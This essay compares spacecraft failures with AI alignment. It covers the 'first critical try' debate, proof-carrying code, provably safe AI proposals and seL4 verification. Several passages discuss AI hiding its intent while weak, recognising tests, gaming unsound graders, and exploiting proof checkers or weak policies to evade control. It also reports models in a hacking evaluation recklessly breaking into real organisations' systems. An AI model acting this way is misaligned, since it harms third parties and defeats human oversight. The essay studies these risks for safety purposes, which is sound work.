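Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. On the way, sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array kept speeding up the flywheels that controlled its orientation. The craft fired small thrusters to slow them, and each firing pushed it slightly off course.

Software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, reported these nudges in pound-seconds, while the navigators at JPL assumed newton-seconds, as the specification required. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated each nudge by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

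NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) shows that there were warnings for months. One method of estimating the craft's path consistently put it closer to Mars than the others did, but nobody resolved the discrepancy. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. In the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The craft could have survived at 80 kilometres, but it came within about 57. The team had an opportunity for one more course correction but had not prepared to use it.

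Tom Gavin of JPL, quoted in a NASA (2009) safety bulletin, said, "The problem here was not the error." People make errors, and Gavin blamed the failure to check the system from end to end. The specification was correct and written down, but nobody made sure the software met it.

NASA's board finished its report on 10 November, with the stated aim of protecting Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land on 3 December. More than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to its possible causes. One branch covered a false touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin explained how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied.

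The lander sent no signal after its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect the ground and trigger engine shutdown. But the legs unfolded during the descent, and that movement could produce a brief false signal. Nobody had required the software to discard it. When the software began checking for touchdown at 40 metres, it treated the earlier signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Spaceflight Now reported that the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, or 22 metres a second, instead of the planned 2.5 metres a second.

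Engineers had tested the whole landing system before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of a design error, so the test produced no false signals. Nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

Even this is only the probable cause. The lander had no radio link during its descent, because the project needed to save money and a link would not help it land. JPL's board thought this was reasonable for a single mission but unjustifiable for a series, since the loss left engineers on later missions nothing to learn from. Investigators had to reconstruct the fault through tests on Earth. They recommended correcting it and adding a radio link on the next lander of the same type. NASA cancelled that mission but later rebuilt the lander and sent it to Mars as Phoenix, which landed safely in 2008.

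The first loss in 1999 therefore did little to help a mission ten weeks later, even though experts had looked for problems and identified the right fault. Learning from failure required time to investigate and another attempt in which to apply the results.

### Repairs from Earth

Several other missions had serious faults that engineers repaired from Earth. A few days after Mars Pathfinder landed in July 1997, its computer began to restart itself. The computer ran many tasks, each with a priority. A low-priority task that collected weather data would briefly lock a shared channel, and a high-priority task sometimes had to wait for the lock. This was harmless unless a medium-priority task interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The high-priority task then had to wait for both. A timer detected the delay and restarted the computer.

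Engineers had seen unexplained restarts before the landing but could not reproduce them. This time they ran a replica on Earth until it failed in the same way. They then changed a setting on Mars so that a task holding a lock temporarily took on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The timer limited what could have been a permanent failure to a lost day's work, and gave the engineers time to find the cause.

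In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent plan and carry out some of the activities of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in 1998 to test new technology. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had examined part of the program with a model checker, a tool that explores every order in which the steps of a model can happen. One of the errors they found involved a task that checks for new events and, if there are none, sleeps until one arrives. If an event arrives between the check and the sleep, the task misses it and may never wake. The programmers corrected this error, but the same kind of gap remained in code that the researchers had not checked. In flight, it caused a deadlock, in which two parts of the program each waited for the other.

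Controllers could stop Remote Agent because the craft also had conventional software to fall back on. They found the cause and completed the experiment later that week. Ground tests had not produced the deadlock, because it required an unlucky coincidence lasting a fraction of a second. The model checker could find such coincidences, but only in the parts of the software that someone had chosen to check.

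The most distant repair was to Voyager 1, which began sending unreadable data in November 2023, 46 years after its launch. Engineers commanded it to return a copy of part of its memory and found that a single chip had failed, losing some essential code. No other place in the memory was big enough to hold all the lost code, so they split it into pieces, stored these in different places, and corrected every reference from one piece to another. They sent the first pieces on 18 April 2024 and waited two days for an answer, since a signal took about 22 and a half hours each way. Readable engineering data came back, and by June all four working instruments were sending science data again.

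The three repairs depended on a working radio link. Viking 1 lost its link in November 1982, after six years of work on the surface of Mars, when controllers sent new software to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and nobody heard from the lander again. Yudkowsky compares the ability to send updates to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight.

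Pathfinder, Remote Agent and Voyager also had no reason to prevent engineers from repairing them, whereas the argument about AI is that a sufficiently capable system might.

### One passage from "before" to "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares build their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, around this difference. They divide the future into a period before any AI could defeat humanity and a period after one could. Alignment has to hold in the second period, but people can survive failed experiments only in the first. They call aligning a superintelligence a "cursed problem" in the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 10*).

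Adler begins a review of the book by comparing the transition from before to after with a lander's entry into the Martian atmosphere, noting that until then engineers have "only approximated the conditions in testing". Adler takes the book's argument to be that superintelligence would be like the hardest of space missions, but harder still, because rocket scientists have precise engineering even for unfamiliar destinations.

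Yudkowsky explains in his essay why the change of conditions could be worse for AI than for a probe. Mars's atmosphere does not behave differently because engineers are testing a lander, but an AI might behave differently while it is too weak to take over. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Similarly, an AI that cannot yet take over will know, if it reasons correctly, that an attempt would fail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could succeed.

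This argument supports a weaker claim than the book's title. Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, calls its central thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Even with only one decisive chance, the odds could be good if alignment turns out to be easy. There may also be more than one chance if an early takeover attempt would fail.

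### Gradual progress and exploding rockets

Many critics focus on what happens beforehand. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to another review of the book, quotes Collier's argument that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal". Today's systems are already quite general but cannot overpower anybody, so developers are getting practice at aligning general systems while mistakes are still survivable.

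Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from the claim that people must get alignment right on that try to the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. He agrees with the first and rejects the second. He gives several reasons to expect useful lessons:

- Training continues as AI becomes more capable, so developers need not align a weak system once and hope that the result survives a sudden leap.
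- Training rewards impressive work, so it works against a system that conceals its abilities. Slightly less capable systems should therefore reveal what is coming.
- Researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker models.
- AI may speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

In the same post, he also writes that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He worries most about institutions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure may not force them to solve it in time.

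SpaceX has built its business on the kind of learning Christiano describes. Its first three Falcon 1 rockets failed to reach orbit, and the fourth succeeded in 2008, when the company had almost run out of money. In April 2023 it launched the first complete Starship and lost it within minutes. Eighteen months later, on the fifth flight, the launch tower caught the returning booster with mechanical arms.

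After a SpaceX rocket exploded in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that someone whose most powerful rocket doesn't reach orbit and land safely on its first flight isn't qualified to run a company building human-level AI, and that no other human is either. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* recounts that Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety and generally likes the rocket analogy, objected that SpaceX's plans had never depended on a perfect first flight. Yudkowsky replied that Elon Musk, who runs the company, would still have preferred one. Yudkowsky thought that people able to make a superintelligence work the first time would also get easier things right the first time.

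This reply doesn't work, because SpaceX had chosen to risk a cheap failure rather than pay to avoid it. One commenter argued that the important question is how much more it would cost to succeed without a failed flight. If it would cost 10% more, developers can manage it. If it would cost ten times as much, only a political decision could make them pay. The explosion is little evidence of which is closer to the truth. A better test is the Space Shuttle, which carried two astronauts on its first flight to orbit in 1981 and brought them home. NASA could not accept losing that flight and prepared accordingly. Its preparation still included experiments, as it had tested the engines on the ground and a glider version in the air.

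A rocket that explodes cannot deliver a satellite, so SpaceX has to fix the fault before it can sell the service. AI companies lack this advantage because an AI with a hidden flaw can be very profitable, which gives them less incentive to look for the flaw.

### How much the lessons carry over

Yudkowsky has since denied saying that people can learn nothing from weaker systems. In the essay on irretrievability, he argues that what they learn may not be enough. France fought the First World War, studied it, and spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would have worked very well in that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which the French command had expected to take at least three days to cross, and France had no time to rebuild its defences. He adds that slow, continuous change doesn't guarantee a second chance, since Mars Observer also travelled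 continuously to Mars and was still lost.

Some of the essay's readers thought this missed the real disagreement. The alignment researcher Sam Marks replied in the comments that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can substantially reduce that probability. He thought Yudkowsky modelled this effect poorly in his writing. Another commenter described the dispute as quantitative, about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

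Gradual progress makes AI safer only if each step makes the next one less risky. Suppose AI passes through 20 levels of capability, and the first carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If people learn nothing useful and each level is as risky as the last, the chance of getting through all 20 without a catastrophe is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If what they learn at each level halves the risk at the next, the chance is about 81%. These numbers are invented, and risk could also rise as systems become more capable.

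The calculation also treats every level as the same kind of test. Yudkowsky objects that one step differs because it is the first at which an AI has a realistic chance of winning. Christiano's reply about deception helps answer this, since researchers can give a weaker model false evidence that it could get away with something and see what it does. That experiment depends on the model believing the evidence, and models increasingly recognise tests.

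In 2026 Anthropic had the opposite problem, with models that were supposed to be in a test but were not. The company had been measuring its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into another computer and find hidden text. In a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. It later disclosed a fourth. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking used in Anthropic's released products, which is normal for such tests.

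In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and recklessly carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It also agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI break-in, examine the incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

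As with Mars Polar Lander's wiring, the testers were mistaken about their own equipment. A tester who assumed the network was closed would have counted a break-in as a success, but the same actions outside the simulation harmed real organisations. The incidents also show that a test can go wrong without any AI trying to deceive the testers.

What happened next gives more support to Christiano's side of the dispute. Unlike the lander's designers, Anthropic had kept complete records, so it could find three incidents in 141,006 runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. The harm was limited, and the company could study it before building stronger models. But the easy fix, reconfiguring a network, would not change how a model weighs evidence that its actions are real. Anthropic will know whether it has corrected that problem only when later models encounter similar evidence, and those models will be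 better at distinguishing tests from real situations.

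## Proof-carrying code, from packet filters to AI

Testing a program means running it, and a capable AI may recognise that it is being tested. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem by letting the receiver judge a program without running it. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it satisfies the receiver's safety rules, and the receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program.

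*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code as a way to protect operating systems. An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the machine and can access all of its memory. Some applications would run faster if they could install some of their own code in the kernel, but one bad instruction there could damage any part of the system. The usual defences were to interpret the code one step at a time, checking it as it ran, or to insert checks into it beforehand, but both slow the code down. A kernel could instead accept only code with a trusted digital signature, but a signature only shows where the code came from, and a trusted author can still sign an unsafe program.

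### How the receiver checks a stranger's code

Necula and Lee's scheme has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It defines which memory a program may read and write, what the receiver guarantees when the program starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The producer writes a program and calculates from it a logical statement, called the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program never breaks the policy. The producer then proves the statement.
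3. The producer sends the program and the proof together.
4. The receiver calculates the verification condition again, from the program that arrived.
5. A small checker decides whether the proof establishes that condition. If it does, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks.

The receiver repeats the calculation in step 4 because a dishonest producer could otherwise send a valid proof of something irrelevant. After step 5, it doesn't matter who the producer was.

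A program that reads one element of an array shows what the condition looks like. Suppose the array holds n numbers and starts at address a. Each number takes up 8 bytes, so element i is at address a + 8i, counting from element 0. The program has four lines:

1. If i < 0, go to line 4.
2. If i ≥ n, go to line 4.
3. Read the number at address a + 8i.
4. Stop.

The receiver's policy allows the program to read only the addresses a + 8j, where j is a whole number and 0 ≤ j < n.

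To find the condition, the receiver works backwards from the end. Line 4 requires nothing. Line 3 requires that address a + 8i is readable. The program reaches line 3 from line 2 only if i < n, so the requirement at line 2 is weaker: *if* i < n, then a + 8i is readable. Line 1 weakens it again in the same way. The whole condition is therefore that, for all values of a, n and i, the policy's guarantee implies

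(0 ≤ i and i < n) ⇒ address a + 8i is readable

The proof is short. Assume the guarantee, and assume 0 ≤ i and i < n. The guarantee holds for every j in that range, including j = i, so a + 8i is readable.

Suppose the programmer makes a common mistake and writes "if i > n" in line 2. The condition must then also hold for i = n, but the policy doesn't make address a + 8n readable, so the condition is false and no valid proof of it exists. If an attacker instead makes this change in transit and leaves the old proof attached, the receiver computes the new condition from the altered code and finds that the proof doesn't match it.

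If an attacker changes the code but the condition remains provable, the program still obeys the policy, though it might not be useful. For example, a program that reads the wrong element would pass, as long as that element is in the array.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The policy let a filter read the message and a small scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, which guaranteed that the filter would finish. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are types of network traffic.

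| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Once the kernel had checked the proofs, the filters ran about 25% faster than versions with inserted checks and about ten times faster than interpreted ones. The TCP filter made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted version, and after 28,000 compared with the version with inserted checks. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute to arrive.

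Some of the speed came from facts that other methods could not use. For example, every packet on this kind of network is at least 64 bytes long. Necula and Lee put that in the policy, so a proof could use it to show that reading an early byte was safe. There was no way to give this fact to the compiler for Modula-3, a programming language designed for safety, so the code it produced still checked those reads as it ran.

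Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking one. The proof-finding program sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. The receiver does none of this work and doesn't need to trust the proof-finding program, which its makers described as a toy. The checker was about five pages of code.

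No method can find a proof for every safe program, but a producer who can't find one can change the program. Adding a bounds check like line 2 of the array example makes the proof easy and slows the program only slightly. Loops are harder because the prover needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write invariants by hand. This way, they certified a 39-instruction checksum routine that ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard version, and the proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

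### A smaller trusted base

The receiver still has to trust its own software, and in early systems there was a lot of it. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, pointed out that the program that calculates the verification condition had 23,000 lines in one commercial system. A bug in it could make the receiver check a proof of the wrong statement. Early systems also relied on built-in rules about types, which people had checked only by hand. One such rule was that if x is the address of a pair, the pair's first item is at x and its second is at x + 1.

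Similar software had already turned out to have a bug. Java programs are usually sent as bytecode, a compact form that the receiving computer checks before running it. A textbook chapter, *Proof-Carrying Code*, treats this as an extreme case of the same idea, because the checker relies on type declarations that come with the untrusted program. In the late 1990s, researchers wrote formal rules for part of the bytecode language to prove that every accepted program sets up its objects before using them. While doing this, they found the bug, which was in the checker that Sun, Java's developer, distributed.

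Appel solved this by removing the condition generator and the built-in rules. His version describes in logic what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory, but defines no next state for an instruction that would break the policy. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer has to prove this from the basic rules of logic and arithmetic, and must also prove any rules about types that the proof uses.

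Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built the smallest checker they could. Its trusted base was less than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. They cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain twelve bugs and theirs about one, though bugs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The program itself had 803 lines and compiled to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read them and check whether the compiler had tampered with the program.

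This approach made proofs longer. One sample, a set of lemmas for later use, ran to 287,285 lines. In *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, Wu, Appel and Stump wanted short proofs without untrustworthy rules. In their design, the producer first sends a full proof that a set of convenient rules is sound, and can then use those rules in short proofs about many programs. This added 366 lines to the checker.

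Proving the checker correct can't eliminate the trusted base, because another checker would have to check that proof. Appel and colleagues thought that any such proof would depend on a larger trusted base than the one it was meant to justify. About 70% of the trusted base was the specification rather than the checker. The specification described the Sparc processor in nearly 1,500 lines and defined "safe" in 105.

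### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro think that the same scheme could keep people in control of AI far more capable than themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose three steps:

1. AI discovers useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI rewrites these as proof-carrying code.
3. A worldwide standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to refuse any code that lacks a proof of compliance. The strictness of the specification depends on the risk.

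They call such hardware provably compliant. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI could also write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

The plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, while the time to check one grows much more slowly. Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, has a 300-line checker whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof gets much easier if someone can guess a useful halfway point. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has 2^40 possibilities, about a trillion. The right intermediate statement splits this into two searches of 2^20, about two million possibilities altogether. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at such guesses, and proofs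 have since become much easier to produce. When they wrote, their best example of a large verified system was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof had taken enormous human effort.

Provable contracts would extend the idea from code to physical actions. A provable contract is a secure piece of hardware that controls a device and allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. The name comes from the "smart contracts" of blockchains, programs that carry out transactions automatically when certain conditions hold. Provable contracts are meant to prevent violations rather than leave a court to punish them afterward, as ordinary contracts do. Meta-contracts would govern changes to other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure.

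Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design program would need a proof that a molecule was safe for people before producing it, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would each need their own proof before operating. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the hardware's secret keys. In a simpler contract, AI chips would stop working unless they received a steady supply of digital tokens, so a regulator could shut them down by withholding the tokens.

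These contracts need very different specifications. The token contract requires a clock and a way to recognise a valid token, and engineers know how to describe both. A proof that a new molecule is safe for people would require a formal account of how molecules affect the human body, which nobody has. In the packet-filter experiment, "safe" meant reading and writing only certain addresses. Proof-carrying code has a good record with policies about what happens inside a computer, but that is little evidence that it would work for policies about harm in the world.

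Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can begin with easier cases. They want to secure computers, blockchains and critical infrastructure before anyone tries to formalise "don't harm humans", which would be a real gain. They think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. However, a computer that met this specification would still let in a thief who had talked an employee into giving up a password.

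### What the proof protects against

The main claim in *Provably safe systems* is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The part about falsehoods is correct if the logic is consistent and the checker works. In the array example, a superintelligence would have no more success than a careless student in proving that the program with "i > n" is safe, because no such proof exists. Few other safeguards protect so strongly against a dishonest prover. A human reviewer might give in to a sufficiently persuasive argument.

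But an AI that wants to cause harm can supply a valid proof, as long as the property it proves doesn't rule that harm out. It would look for weak points in the rest of the trusted base, starting with the policy. For example, a packet filter that discards every message satisfies Necula and Lee's policy. If an AI can choose among thousands of programs that all comply, the proof doesn't stop it from choosing the worst one.

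The hardware model is another weak point. Necula and Lee left the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and its timing out of their model, because a complete description would have been very complex and hard to trust. In 2018 Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and others published an attack called Spectre that uses both. To save time, a processor guesses the result of a bounds check like line 2 and starts on the read in line 3 before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the number it read. But if the program has already used that number to choose the address of another read, that second read leaves a trace in the cache, and an attacker can work out the number by timing later reads. The proof for the array program is still valid, but it describes a machine that doesn't guess. One early demonstration of Spectre used Linux's packet-filter system to read the kernel's memory.

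A more detailed model would have caught Spectre, but it would also have been longer and harder to check. The description of the Sparc already made up more than half of Appel and colleagues' trusted base, and it too omitted the cache. For a DNA synthesiser or a drone, the model would also have to cover motors, sensors and chemicals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Spectre suggests a more immediate problem, because it broke those proofs under existing physics, through guessing that engineers had deliberately designed into the processors.

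The checker could also be faulty, as Lean's kernel was until its developers fixed it in July 2026. Accidental bugs rarely matter to an honest mathematician, because an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger them. But Appel and colleagues point out that an attacker can study the checker and its compiler, then design a false proof that exploits a bug. A very capable AI would be good at this. The best defences are to keep the checker tiny and to use several independent checkers, but Appel and colleagues had no independent version of their specification to compare with the original.

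On complexity, Tegmark and Omohundro say that people need to understand only the specifications and the checker. That is true, but the specification can be much larger than the checker, and it includes the model of the world outside the program. They do list better hardware models, sensors and tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is correct for a finite machine, because a list of everything it could possibly do would count as a proof. But a chip with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find or store it. A system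 could therefore be safe even if nobody ever proves it. They accept this, but say that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could manipulate. Their argument is a good reason to prefer proof where it is available, but it doesn't show that proof will be available for the systems that matter most.

### Giving up neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their scheme will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. A network would do the learning, and people would then use a conventional program with the same abilities. Either a language model could write that program directly, or another AI could extract the algorithm from the trained network's weights. The second approach would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute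 their outputs.

They argue that this need not make AI less capable. Networks learn well because training can improve them through small adjustments to the weights, an advantage that no longer matters after training. This is plausible for some tasks. As a research challenge, they suggest training a network to sort lists and then recovering the sorting algorithm from its weights. The recovered algorithm would be a few lines long and could be checked against the existing two-clause specification of sorting.

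A chatbot has no such specification. Its abilities may also include a huge number of particular facts and exceptions. If so, a faithful translation could be about as long as the list of weights, and just as hard to prove anything about. A shorter translation might be provable but omit much of what made the network useful. Developers who would have to replace a successful product with a weaker one have a strong reason to resist the standard. The scheme protects people only if it covers all powerful hardware.

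The method may also come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence before it could turn all of its own knowledge into code. If so, the method would be available only after people had built the kind of system it was supposed to make safe.

### Models that prove each answer

A developer can avoid this drawback by keeping the network and requiring a proof of each answer instead. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model that can supply such proofs a self-proving model. In the paper's example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that average doesn't show whether 42 is correct.

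Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. The mathematics of the task makes a short proof possible. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can support the claim with two more numbers, −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both original numbers, and that

−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21

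Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21. The verifier needs a few multiplications and divisions, and does not need to know how the model found its numbers.

For harder problems the verifier may ask a series of questions, some of them random, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. The verifier must have two properties:

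- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince it of the correct answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability greater than a small number s.

Soundness holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and a complete description of the verifier. It is a property of the verifier alone, so it doesn't depend on the model's training.

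The model's success rate is still an average. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on inputs from a given source, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. With β = 0.9 and s = 0.001, at least 89.9% of its answers are correct. When the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask again or try another model, so a bad model wastes the user's time but rarely gets a wrong answer accepted.

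Developers can train a model for this by showing it records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or by letting it try and rewarding it when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of the second method. But many graders used in such training aren't sound. A wrong program can pass the tests for a coding task, and models learn to write such programs, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

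A self-proving model fits Necula and Lee's scheme better than a rewritten chatbot does, because the receiver checks a limited claim and can treat its source as a black box. Someone still has to define the correct answer and design a sound verifier for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that Amit and colleagues rely on a hand-designed verifier, and studies verifiers that are trained networks. A trained verifier could cover questions that nobody knows how to formalise, but there would no longer be a proof that it rejects wrong answers.

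For many questions, the only available verifier is a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines the case where the person reviewing a model's answer may make mistakes. The classical theorems assume the verifier carries out every check exactly, so they do not protect a reviewer who skips a step or finds a bad argument convincing.

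## The seL4 kernel and other verified software

The largest packet filter that Necula and Lee certified had 47 instructions. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains little beyond the functions that need a kernel's unrestricted access to the machine. It shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs, and checks permissions. Almost everything else, including the drivers that operate disks and network cards, runs outside the kernel as ordinary programs. A program can use a block of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token of permission that the kernel keeps and that programs cannot forge.

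In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues describe a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does only what a mathematical specification allows. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

### From specification to C code

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The table shows how each level describes one of the kernel's jobs, choosing which task the processor runs next.

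| Level | How the kernel chooses the next task | Length in Isabelle (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any task that is ready to run, or idle | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | Search the queues from the highest priority down, take the first task that is ready, and idle if there is none | 13,000 |
| C code | Carry out the same search with particular data structures in memory | 15,000 |

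One description refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R between the states of the detailed kernel and the states of the abstract one. They then showed, for every possible step, that

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed kernel can go from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the two kernels start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps, by the same kind of induction as in the sorting proof. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

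A refinement can narrow the choices that the higher level leaves open. The abstract rule for choosing tasks permits a kernel that always idles, much as the one-clause specification of sorting permitted an empty list. The executable specification rules out such a kernel.

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request. This includes malicious programs, because the proof puts no limit on what a program does with the memory it controls. Klein and colleagues concede that the code could still have precisely the bugs that the specification contains. But the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it.

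Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They proved that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved two security properties above the level of the abstract specification. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn data without permission. The seL4 project warns that not all of these proofs are available for every processor type and configuration.

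### What made the proof feasible

Researchers at UCLA tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s. In five person-years they finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications they needed made the kernel about ten times slower.

The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. Nine of those 20 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines long, more than 20 for each line of C. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years, including its proof.

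Most of the work on the specifications went into invariants, statements that are true before and after every kernel operation. For example, the kernel may keep waiting tasks in a list where each entry records the addresses of its two neighbours, and one invariant is that these addresses always match up. Every operation has to be checked against this invariant, even those that don't edit the list, because any of them might overwrite an address by accident. The team proved more than 150 invariants, each for the whole kernel. Doubling both the operations and the invariants would quadruple the number of combinations to check, so seL4's small size helped a great deal.

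The team also designed the kernel to make the proof easier:

- The kernel mostly ignores signals from devices while it is working and checks for them at a few chosen points. The proof therefore doesn't have to consider an interruption after every instruction.
- The verified version runs on a single processor, so two parts of the kernel never run at once.
- Programs outside the kernel decide who gets how much memory. The proof has to show only that the kernel carries out these decisions safely.
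- The programmers avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as jumps to arbitrary places in a function.

These choices slow seL4 only slightly. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that it passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel without a proof.

Before the team started to verify the C code, students using the kernel and other programmers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. In one case, a chip returned 255 to report that no device needed attention, but the code checked for zero.

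Changes to a verified kernel can require a lot of proof work. The seL4 team added an operation that combined several existing ones, which took a day to write and less than a week to verify. But another new feature, a permission to reply that a program can use only once, changed less than 5% of the code and broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### What the proof takes for granted

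seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list of assumptions, which includes the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code, which starts the kernel, are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- No other device corrupts the memory. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so anyone who connects one has to verify its driver as well.
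- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

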